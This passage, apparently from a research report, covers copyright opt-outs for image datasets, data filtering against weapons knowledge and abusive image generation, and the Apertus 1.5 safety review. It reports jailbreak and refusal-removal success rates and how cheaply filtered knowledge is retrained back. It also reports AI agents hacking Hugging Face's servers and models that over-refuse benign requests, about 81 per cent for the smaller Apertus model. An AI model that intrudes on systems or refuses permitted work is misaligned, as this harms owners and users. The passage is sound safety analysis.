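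The cases involved different laws, models and evidence, which may explain part of the disagreement. GEMA could show that the models output recognisable lyrics and melodies. Stable Diffusion can also reproduce training pictures, but only a few. Those few could still count as copies under the Munich approach, and everyone who downloaded the weights would receive them, but releasing the weights would be lawful under the London approach.

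A vision-language model that outputs only text is at less risk from the Munich approach, because no prompt can make it return a photograph. It could still reproduce a memorised caption or the text of a scanned page. Xu and colleagues cite respect for copyright as a reason for training Apertus with the Goldfish loss, which reduces exact memorisation.

US law has no general exception for text and data mining, so developers rely on fair use. Courts assess fair use by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, although one said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case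 summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the question remains open for image generators and chatbots.

### How an opt-out reaches a picture

The most common machine-readable opt-out is robots.txt, a text file that a website owner places at a fixed address on the site. It lists crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, and the parts of the site that each should not visit. For example, an owner can tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, not to visit any of the site. Because the format is standard, a program can check millions of sites without interpreting prose.

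The robots.txt file was designed to control future visits by crawlers, but most training data comes from past visits. Xu and colleagues therefore apply it retroactively in Apertus 1.5. If a site's owner blocks AI crawlers this year, the team also excludes copies of the site's pages from earlier years. LAION could not have noticed such a change because it downloaded its pictures only once.

Checking whether an opt-out covers a picture requires the address of the web page where the picture appeared. MINT-1T, a large collection of mixed text and images, includes that address for the material taken from web pages. The Apertus team could compare these addresses with a database of robots.txt files from the sites in FineWeb, a text corpus. The team had two ways to treat a site missing from the database.

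An allow-list keeps only pictures from sites in the database, which would discard about 96 per cent of MINT-1T's images. An exclusion list removes only pictures from sites known to have opted out, which is about 2 per cent. For 1,000 images, the results are:

kept with the allow-list = 1,000 × (1 − 0.96) = 40

kept with the exclusion list = 1,000 × (1 − 0.02) = 980

At least 940 of the 1,000 images therefore come from sites the database does not cover. The team used the exclusion list, as it had for text, so it kept these images without knowing whether their sites had opted out.

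That choice is consistent with the general exception, which permits mining unless somebody has reserved the right. But a site with no record may still have reserved its rights, so the low figure of 2 per cent does not show that few owners object. The team could reduce the uncertainty by fetching robots.txt from the sites with no record, but the check would still miss plain-language bans such as the one on the stock agency's website.

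### When only the image's address survives

Many websites store their pictures on another company's servers, which have a separate robots.txt file. A photographer's robots.txt may forbid AI crawlers, but the address of each picture points to the hosting company, so a program that checks only the host's file misses the opt-out. The program keeps the photographer's pictures if the host permits crawling, but if the host forbids it, the program discards the pictures of all the host's thousands of customers, including those who don't object.

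Some datasets keep only an image's web address or the name of another dataset the image came from. For these images, Xu and colleagues do not treat the hosting service as the owner, and they record that opt-out filtering by website is not technically possible. Their retroactive opt-out therefore does not work for them.

LAION-5B lists the address of each image but not the page that displayed it, so users cannot tell from the dataset which page to check for an opt-out. The Common Crawl data from which LAION-5B was built did identify the page, and keeping that information in one more column would have let every later user check opt-outs.

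Timing also limits opt-outs. The Apertus team fixes the list of datasets before each training stage, because changing it partway through would make the training program skip or repeat examples without warning. An opt-out that arrives during a stage may therefore not take effect until the next one. Apertus 1.5 also started from the weights of Apertus 1.0, so it may still be influenced by pages whose owners opted out between the two releases. Removing that influence would require retraining from scratch.

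Photographers often do not control the opt-out for their own pictures. They cannot edit the robots.txt file of a stock agency, a newspaper or a customer who licensed the photograph. DOCMA's *Datenhunger oder Fortschritt?* asks how a photographer is supposed to attach a valid reservation to thousands of pictures spread over many platforms and years. The absence of an opt-out is therefore weak evidence of consent, even where it is enough to make the copying lawful.

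### Licence errors in repackaged datasets

Licences avoid this problem when the owner has granted them. But datasets are often assembled from older datasets, and the new collection's licence may not match those of its parts. Suppose someone combines ten sets of medical images, one of which allows only non-commercial use, and publishes the collection under a licence that permits any use. The compiler had no right to permit commercial use of that set, so a company that relies on the new licence could still infringe the original publisher's rights. If another project then includes the collection under its own licence, the original restriction becomes even harder to find.

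For composite medical and satellite collections, Xu and colleagues review the original source, its version, its declared licence and the datasets it contains, rather than relying on the collection's overall licence. They then select only the approved parts or individual records. They exclude material limited to non-commercial or research use, because anyone may use Apertus commercially. They also exclude "share-alike" material, whose licence requires adaptations to carry the same terms. It is unsettled whether a model trained on a work counts as an adaptation of it.

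The team publishes the results in a spreadsheet that gives the version and licence of every source, so a rights holder can look up a dataset and dispute an entry. The review can cover individual samples only where their origin is recorded. It would also miss a false statement made when a work was first uploaded, such as a free licence that someone attached to another person's photograph.

### Research corpora and commercial models

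AG Bildkunst, a German group that represents picture creators, calls the December 2025 ruling a set of instructions for circumventing copyright. It objects that a non-profit can collect pictures under the research exception, which nobody can opt out of, and then give the results to companies. According to photoscala, the group particularly objects to the court's view that later training on the dataset also counts as applied research, because it thinks this erases the legal line between commercial and non-commercial mining. DOCMA objects on economic grounds that LAION-5B became the basis for Stable Diffusion, which now competes with the people whose pictures it was trained on.

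The Hamburg court reasoned that open publication makes research available to everybody, inevitably including companies. German law excludes a research organisation from the exception if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results, but a freely downloadable index gives no company preferential access.

A stronger reply is that LAION's exception covers only LAION's own copies. A company that trains on the pictures makes its own copies and needs its own legal basis for them. A company selling an image generator is not a non-commercial research organisation, even if its work counts as applied research, so it would have to use the general exception and respect machine-readable opt-outs.

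This reply is persuasive about the law but less so about practice. The research exception allowed LAION to include pictures whose owners had opted out. The company was then supposed to remove them, but the index lacked the page addresses it needed to do so. The law still protects the opt-out in theory, but the information needed to honour it is lost when the data passes from the researcher to the company. Researchers who publish these indexes could largely fix this by including page addresses and marking the opt-outs they know about.

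Better opt-outs would not satisfy those who want payment. DOCMA reports that VG Bild-Kunst, the collecting society that supports Kneschke's case, is working on collective licences and wants developers to train only on works whose owners have opted in. Adobe already pays bonuses to contributors whose stock pictures it uses to train its image generator, Firefly. A non-profit that gives its corpus away has no sales revenue to pay for billions of pictures, so a general duty to license could end projects like LAION's.

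In November 2026 the German government proposed charging for the output of AI models. According to Deutsche Wirtschafts-Nachrichten's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten*, providers of generative AI services would pay through collecting societies. Only rights holders who let developers train on their works for free would receive the money, but those who opt out could still negotiate individual licences. The charge would fall on companies that earn money from models and spare those who publish research data. It is less clear who would pay when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The European Commission plans a package of laws for the second quarter of 2027 that will touch on copyright, but its content is undecided.

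### Whether secrecy avoids lawsuits

Kneschke could sue because LAION had published its data and he found his pictures in it. The publisher Like Company had no such evidence that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, so Szpunar rejected the questions about training as hypothetical, Rhein-Zeitung reports. The publisher's remaining claims concern what the chatbot retrieves and displays when it answers questions, which outsiders can observe.

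Keeping training data secret did not protect OpenAI or Suno in Munich, because GEMA knew the songs and could get the models to reproduce or closely imitate them without having a copy of the data. The court also ordered Suno to hand over documents about its use of the works and its revenue. Secrecy therefore gives developers little protection against the owners of famous works that a model has memorised, but far more against someone like Kneschke, whose photograph may have influenced a model without leaving a recognisable trace in any output.

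LAION was sued after publishing its dataset, but so far it has not been found liable. It won in both Hamburg courts, and its published account of how it built the dataset matched the narrow use that the judges approved, which was to download images, compare them with their text descriptions and then discard them. But the case has lasted for years, which is a heavy burden for a small non-profit and may persuade other dataset publishers to keep their data private.

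Keeping training data secret may become less of an advantage. EU rules already require developers to publish a summary of their training content, although a summary will rarely identify individual photographs. The German government also wants providers to prove that they comply with EU copyright law wherever they train their models, and wants rights holders to be able to check whether developers respected their opt-outs. A project that publishes its sources already provides much of the evidence for such a check, if it kept the web addresses of the pages it used.

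## Misuse of released models, and what the data adds to it

People can use a released model to make abusive images or to get help with crimes and dangerous science. The weights alone are enough for most of this. The training data matters in fewer cases, mainly when a developer has kept hazardous material out of the corpus and somebody wants to put it back.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

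A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it and close their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or recall copies that run on private computers. Users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

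### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, which it accused of stealing US research through distillation (training on another model's outputs).

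US technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both sell access to closed models. The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control over their own data. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

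A recent incident supports the point that open weights can help defenders. OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models such as Claude, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that it had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He is most worried that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, whether or not they release the weights. His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not help with either, because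 the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He instead wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei and the signatories disagree most clearly about who benefits from wide access. He thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's argument about defenders mainly concerns cybersecurity, where a software company can often fix a flaw within days, so each side could be right about a different field. Both also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that open models make more useful.

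In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the report's 12 recommendations, which include banning these models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The chairs also want a national programme to build American open-weight models with public computing power, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

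Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about specific security risks. The report warns that ordinary security checks might miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren points out that this is probably true of any AI system. The chairs' larger concern is dependence on China. In August 2026, 60 per cent of US requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Dependence is a different problem from misuse, and measures against one may do nothing about the other.

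Training data played little part in the dispute. The signatories asked for public investment in shared datasets, and the House chairs objected to American data-labelling companies supplying Chinese developers.

### Marginal risk

The dispute is easier to assess with the idea of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

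CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, to produce instructions for making explosives and chemical weapons. This showed that the model's safeguards had failed, but estimating the marginal risk also requires knowing whether the instructions were correct and whether the same person could have got them from a search engine or another model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to models with search tools. If a model can give dangerous information only after looking it up, it probably adds little, because the user could have searched without it.

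The marginal risk of a release depends heavily on what is already available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that advanced open-weight models tend to be only several months behind the best closed ones. If similar weights are already public, one more release adds little risk, but small increases can accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before, the total increase is 1.05¹⁰ − 1, or about 63 per cent, even though every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk.

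### What a corpus adds for someone who has the weights

The marginal risk of publishing the training data depends on how much a misuser who already has the weights gains from having the data too. The gain is usually small, because the weights already hold what the model learned from the data.

A misuser could in principle use the corpus to train a new model without any safeguards, but this is expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes a price of $4 an hour for a high-end chip. At that price, the 225,000 GPU-hours of main training for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model would cost about $900,000, not counting the earlier training of Apertus 1.0. Modifying the released weights is far cheaper. An organisation that could afford to train from scratch could probably also collect its own data from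 the web.

A corpus could be more useful as a place to find hazardous material. Most of its contents are also on the public web, but a hosted corpus can preserve files that have since disappeared. Labels can also make hazardous material easier to find. LAION's unsafe scores, for example, help users exclude pornography but also let others select it.

In specialist science, good data may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues cite WMDP, a set of documents and test questions on weapons-related subjects that cost more than $200,000 to make. Researchers made it as a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material. A misuser who wanted to teach a model dangerous biology would need similar documents, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous ones to be harder to assemble. They also say that how the effort put into such a collection affects the result is not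 well understood. A ready-sorted collection would save a misuser much more work than the same documents scattered through a corpus of hundreds of millions.

All this matters much more if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Data filtering means removing chosen material from a corpus before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could keep a language model from learning biology relevant to weapons, even if someone with the weights later tried to train it on the subject. They trained several text models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how their data was filtered and which safeguards were added later.

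The filter first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words. A classifier then checked the flagged documents and restored those it classed as harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

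The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Many of these were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four options. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

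The team then trained the models further on the kind of text it had filtered out. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards the team tested withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other safeguards. This is useful because people often adapt open-weight models for harmless purposes and could remove a weaker safeguard by accident.

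Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only after reading a particular scientific abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. They answered less well when the team added circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and information in the prompt.

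Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can be abusive without special knowledge.

The resistance is strong compared with that of other safeguards but weak in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that overcoming it would cost less than $100 in computing power if suitable data were already available. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard the data is to get.

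Newer methods may make removed knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. In a model with 1 billion weights, restoring that knowledge would take over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Jaggi also helps lead Apertus, a fully open project that may be among the first to use the method.

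### Publishing what the filter removed

A developer that wants to be fully open has to decide whether to publish the material it filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, the filtered training data and the filtering code, but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. This offers only partial protection because the original corpus and the filtering code are both public. The removed set also contains a lot of ordinary science. When the team applied the classifier to data for the final training phase, the share of documents removed fell from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent, because nearly half of the flagged documents were classified as harmless. Dangerous documents are harder to pick out from the output of such a broad filter than they would be from a published list ranked by hazard.

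Keeping the filter secret also carries risks. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same techniques can remove historical events or political views from a model. Someone who filters a public dataset can also influence every model that other developers train on it without those developers knowing. Publishing the filter lets them see what was removed.

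A reasonable compromise is to publish the filtering rules and the amount of material removed, and to give the removed documents only to researchers with a good reason to study them. The WMDP benchmark already does something similar. Its questions are public, but researchers have to apply for the biology documents.

### Withholding pathogen data

Some developers of biological models leave a narrow class of data out of training. The training data of Evo 2, a DNA model, contains no genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. The training data of ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Both exclusions were meant to make the released weights less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

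Maiwald and colleagues tested how well filtering works by training protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations and were scored on how well their ranking agreed with laboratory results, with 1 as perfect agreement. Filtering lowered the largest model's score for viral proteins by 0.124 on average and hardly changed its score for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and there was almost none for some others, including the family that contains influenza.

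Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this training took $47 to $79 of computing time for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to be far higher to stop a determined group.

The removed proteins came from a public database, so anyone who wanted to restore the model's knowledge of them could download them. Leaving such data out of training does little if it stays available elsewhere, and sequences that have been public for years cannot be withdrawn. Restrictions could be more effective for new laboratory results on dangerous pathogens, which their owners have not yet published. Such restrictions would hinder researchers who need the same results to develop vaccines and treatments.

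A developer might reduce that drawback by making two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that concentrate risky knowledge in a small part of the weights, which the developer can delete before release while keeping the complete version for trusted users. A developer could also filter the training data first and later teach the missing knowledge to a separate copy. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this would be reasonably efficient for a developer but quite expensive for an attacker. That advantage disappears if the attacker can get the data cheaply and the model is small.

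### Filtering the data of image generators

With an image generator, the picture itself can be the harm. The best evidence on filtering comes from Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, who trained the same generator several times on data with different proportions of unsafe images. These included nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm, but no illegal material. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, and a classifier judged how many were unsafe. With about 8 million training images, the results were:

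| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe pictures generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

These rates are much higher than in normal use, because 9,000 of the 10,000 prompts were attempts to get unsafe pictures. With ordinary prompts, about 1 per cent of the pictures were unsafe however much the team had filtered the data. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality, and worked best for nudity and sexual content, where the model has to learn what something looks like. It had little effect on hateful images and self-harm.

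The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the training dataset included 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6 per cent of the generated pictures were unsafe if the dataset held 8 million images, and 26.2 per cent if it held 1 million. A publisher therefore can't judge the effect of a very large corpus from the number of unsafe images alone.

Most surprisingly, a model trained on no known unsafe images still produced many unsafe pictures. Some unsafe training images could have escaped the filter, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment using only images that four classifiers all considered safe. The rate of unsafe pictures fell only from 16.6 to 13.6 per cent. The model had probably learned to combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures. Further training of the first filtered model on a small set of attractive, entirely safe images raised its rate from 16.6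 to 25.3 per cent, perhaps because it made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic.

This result is much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues obtained for biology. A language model can't easily infer a specialised laboratory fact from unrelated documents, but an image generator routinely combines things that appeared separately in its training data.

Removing CSAM from a corpus can achieve only so much, because a generator can combine adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal to remove all pictures of children from the training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless substitute and measured how easily a model could produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

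The best of more than 20 automatic methods tested for finding pictures of children detected about 94 per cent of them, which would leave millions in a corpus of billions. Models trained on the filtered data needed at most 12 attempts to produce the substitute picture with 95 per cent probability. Further training, which requires access to the weights, removed nearly all the remaining protection. Filtering also had side effects, such as making one model worse at drawing playgrounds.

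A better detector would not solve the problem for open weights. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. None of their prompts produced the character, but the model learned it after further training on pictures of it. They conclude that removing pictures of children gives limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

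The history of Stable Diffusion fits these results. Creţu and colleagues report that the first versions, whose training data included sexual images, are popular with people who make child abuse images. For version 2, the developers removed the images that LAION's classifier had rated as most likely to be unsafe. Other researchers later showed that version 2 could still produce sexually explicit pictures. Version 2 also differs from the first versions in resolution and text encoder, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much the filtering achieved.

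People who preferred the unfiltered version 1 could keep and share their copies, so version 2 could not replace it for them. If Stability AI and its partners had run the model only on their own servers, they could have withdrawn version 1 when version 2 was ready. Filtering can therefore make a new release less harmful, but it does not change weights that are already public.

LAION contributed to this misuse by publishing its corpus, which made it easier for others to train and release Stable Diffusion. Individual offenders gain much less from the corpus because they can adapt an existing generator instead of training one from billions of images.

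Developers may eventually be able to remove a subject from a generator without losing what else the model learned from pictures of that subject. *Pristine Models* (2026) describes a way to train on all the data while storing knowledge of chosen subjects, such as celebrities or weapons, in a removable part of the model. The developer would have to delete that part before releasing the weights. Further training could still bring a deleted subject back, as suggested by the finding that a model can learn a completely new character.

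### Vision-language models

Vision-language models that answer only in text, such as Apertus 1.5 and Molmo, cannot produce abusive images. Their main risks are closer to those of a text model, although they can also give advice about a photograph or diagram. The Apertus team tested for several kinds of misuse before release.

O'Brien and colleagues studied only text models and recommend similar experiments with multimodal ones. Filtering multimodal data is likely to be harder, because the publisher would first have to extract the text from every image. Like the text models, a filtered multimodal model could probably still use the missing facts if a user supplied them in the prompt, for example in a picture of a textbook page.

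Someone could also use the captioned pictures in a vision-language model's corpus to train an image generator. Releasing ordinary photographs and charts adds little risk, because capable generators are already available and other captioned collections are far larger. The added risk would be higher for a collection with many sexual or violent images, especially if they had detailed captions, which make such data useful for training.

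## How fully open projects review safety before release

Nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded, so reviewers have to find serious safety problems before release. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus passed four million downloads within about a year of its launch.

Apertus 1.5 is a good main example because Xu and colleagues published a detailed account of its review in October 2026, including checks they left out or did not finish. The account also describes faults the team investigated after release, so outsiders could judge the whole review only once the weights were public.

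### Checking the data

The data review dealt mostly with each dataset's source, version and licence. It did much less to check what the pictures and recordings contained.

For text, the team removed personal information and applied toxicity filters in several languages. For images and audio, it used programs to discard broken files, check image resolution and convert everything to standard formats. Otherwise, it kept the original publishers' filtering.

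The team did screen the web addresses from which it downloaded pictures, but only to block sites on security blocklists. It sent all downloads through a proxy, a program that checks each request before passing it on. Before every download run, the proxy loaded fresh public lists of addresses linked to malware and other attacks. It also checked any address a website redirected a request to. Encryption hides the exact page from the proxy, so if a list named one harmful page on an encrypted site, the proxy blocked the whole site.

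In the first full run, the proxy rejected fewer than one download in 10,000. Xu and colleagues state that the proxy protects the network and does not comprehensively scan for sexual or violent content. It would let through a violent picture on an ordinary photo-sharing site.

A broader scan looks technically feasible because the team already had most of the tools. It used a small vision-language model to sort the 821.6 million image samples for the smaller Apertus model into categories such as documents and medical images. A similar scan could have flagged images that looked sexual or violent, although people would have had to review the uncertain cases.

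The team also compared perceptual hashes of training images with those of about 950,000 benchmark images to find leaked test questions. Searching for known child abuse images works much the same way, but requires restricted hash lists like those LAION used to clean its corpus. The team might also have had to compute different kinds of hash to match those lists.

A dataset publisher's checks can miss mistakes, which can then pass through a later project's checks and into its model. In BLIP3 Grounding 50M, an outside dataset that the team used, some captions still contained parts of the instructions given to the model that wrote them. The fault was harmless, but automated checks on the data missed it, and the team noticed only when its own partly trained model began to repeat the instructions.

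Xu and colleagues describe one content check on pictures. They had another model write new English explanations for two collections of memes and dropped the memes it flagged as unsafe. They do not report how many it flagged.

Most of the Apertus training data was already public, so listing it made little new material available. The team also published its own data, including a mixture of example conversations, comparisons of good and bad answers, and collections named after NASA, the Smithsonian, Our World in Data and the Swiss mapping agency. Xu and colleagues explain how they reviewed licences but do not document a separate check of whether publishing these datasets could cause harm. The named collections are probably low risk, given their sources.

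### Teaching the model to refuse

After the main training, developers train a model on example conversations so that it behaves as an assistant. Apertus 1.5 learned from 3.7 million text examples, of which about 16,000 (0.4 per cent) showed how to refuse a harmful request.

Most of these refusals came from Llama-Nemotron Safety, a public dataset. Some of its answers refused harmless requests and a few gave harmful help, so the team had one open-weight model write new answers and another check them.

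The next safety-related stage was preference alignment. For each of about 243,000 requests, the smaller Apertus model wrote 12 answers. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B scored each answer for helpfulness. Training then made answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely.

The last stage trained the smaller model to follow the published Apertus charter. It used 8,354 prompts, mostly about safety and values, and worked as follows:

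1. The model answers a prompt.
2. The judge reads the answer and the charter, and writes feedback on how the answer could follow the charter more closely.
3. The training program calculates how likely the model would have been to choose each word of its answer if it had seen the feedback.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the model moves towards those choices without seeing the feedback.

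The stage took two hours on 32 supercomputer nodes. The team also tried having the model criticise its own answers. This improved adherence to the charter more than using an outside judge did, with win rates in judged comparisons of 73.2 per cent and 67.4 per cent respectively. But it lowered mathematics scores by about 3 per cent, so the team chose the outside judge. Most companies do not publish decisions to accept weaker adherence to their principles in order to keep a capability.

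The larger model skipped the charter stage, which is safety-related, because its mathematics scores had dropped in trials. After the release, the team traced the drop to a fixable mistake, an inconsistent setting in the program that splits text into tokens. Skipping the stage probably had little effect. The larger model scored 72.2 on the team's charter benchmark without it, compared with 66.7 for the smaller model after the stage, and a corrected run added only 2.4 per cent.

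Preference alignment and charter training used only text. The models therefore received little direct training in refusing harmful requests that included images.

### What the benchmarks found

The team tested this weakness with MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with pictures meant to draw an answer out of the model. It ran the same test on several other models that people can download:

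| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| EuroVLM-9B | 52.1% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 38.0% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 28.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18.0% |

Xu and colleagues consider their models within the normal range for their size. That is fair for the larger one, but attacks on the smaller one succeeded about one and a half times as often as attacks on Molmo2-8B. Letting the smaller model reason before it answered lowered its attack success rate only to 34.2 per cent. Text-only safety training may partly explain the higher rate, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison.

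Results were similar on HarmBench, a test of harmful written requests. The smaller Apertus model complied with 1.3 per cent of direct requests but 31.5 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round refusals. Its overall rate was 26.5 per cent, compared with 35.2 per cent for Apertus 1.0, so jailbreaks must have made up about five sixths of the test. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model of similar size, complied with only 1.6 per cent, which shows that such models can be much more resistant as long as nobody modifies the weights.

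Some results got worse between versions. On a test for toxic text in several languages, the smaller model's score rose from 4.7 to 7.9 per cent and the larger one's from 3.7 to 7.0. Xu and colleagues describe toxicity as low throughout, which is reasonable for the absolute figures but leaves out the increase. Both models improved on tests of social bias and of recognising hateful statements.

The team also used the WMDP questions on weapons-related subjects as a rough measure of dangerous knowledge. The smaller model's score rose from 51.4 to 53.5 per cent and the larger one's from 54.9 to 56.7. O'Brien and colleagues found that many WMDP questions are easy to guess, so these scores are weak evidence of dangerous knowledge. The team did not try to lower the scores, because the questions also partly measure general ability.

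Safety training also made the models refuse many harmless requests. The team measured this with the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of requests that look harmful but are mostly benign. A request of this kind might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. The refusal rates after each stage were:

| Stage completed | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | 3.6% | 2.9% |
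| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 7.6% | 24.7% |
| Preference alignment | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| Charter training | 81.5% | not used |

Because some of the requests deserve a refusal, Xu and colleagues treat the figures as a trend, not an exact error rate. Nearly all of the smaller model's increase came from preference alignment, while charter training added only 2.5 points. The judge used during preference alignment scored only helpfulness, but it may have scored refusals higher when a request looked dangerous.

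The smaller model refuses about four fifths of these mostly benign requests, while nearly a third of jailbreaks still succeed. It seems to react more to a request's wording than to what the user would gain from the answer. This is a poor tradeoff for an open-weight model, because anyone determined to misuse it can remove the refusals, while a nurse or teacher who uses it as released has to put up with them. The team says the problem of making the model less cautious without weakening its safety behaviour remains unsolved.

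### Tests that could block the release

Benchmarks measure how often a model fails but give little indication of how much harm a failure could do. The team therefore also tested every release candidate by hand, and a single risk that was both likely and serious could block the release.

The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because many people in Switzerland use it, it has less training data and it is written in a different alphabet. To test malicious uses, they held long conversations while pretending to have an innocent interest. They also made versions of the models with the refusals removed, to find out what someone could do with a modified model.

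| Area | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Chemical and other indiscriminate weapons | Realistic-looking recipes, but none sufficient for building a weapon at home or more informative than the web |
| Military and insurgent knowledge | Nothing useful |
| Propaganda | Common free detectors recognised the text as machine-written |
| Help with sexual abuse | More refusals than Apertus 1.0; with refusals removed, no more helpful than similar modified models |
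| Cyberattacks | Limited usefulness, well below other common open-weight models |
| Instructions hidden in pictures | The models did not follow them |
| Known false narratives | Little repetition |
| Harmful health advice | The models warned users, except in Serbian |
| False claims about private people | Mostly refused or qualified, except that in Serbian the models could accept an invented lawsuit as real |

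The sexual abuse tests are stronger evidence because they drew on cases from published decisions of the Swiss Supreme Court, and so reflected clearly illegal conduct. The propaganda test is less convincing because most people who read a social media post never put it through a detector.

The weapons test assumed an attacker working at home with moderate skills. It left out biological weapons, which require special equipment to make, and nuclear weapons, whose parts are hard to obtain. Xu and colleagues accept that tests for these weapons matter for the most capable models but do not consider them a main concern for medium-sized ones like Apertus. Later, more capable versions will need a test of biology.

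Three outside organisations had early access to the candidates:

- Spiez Lab, part of the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection, assessed knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
- The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence procurement agency, assessed overall risk.
- Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, assessed usefulness for cyberattacks.

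Xu and colleagues report only the security company's findings separately, not those of the two government bodies. The company found that the models were too unreliable at producing output in a fixed format to automate attacks. Xu and colleagues say the safety team judged that none of the findings on cyberattacks increased the risk. Readers therefore know who had access but mostly have to rely on the team's summary.

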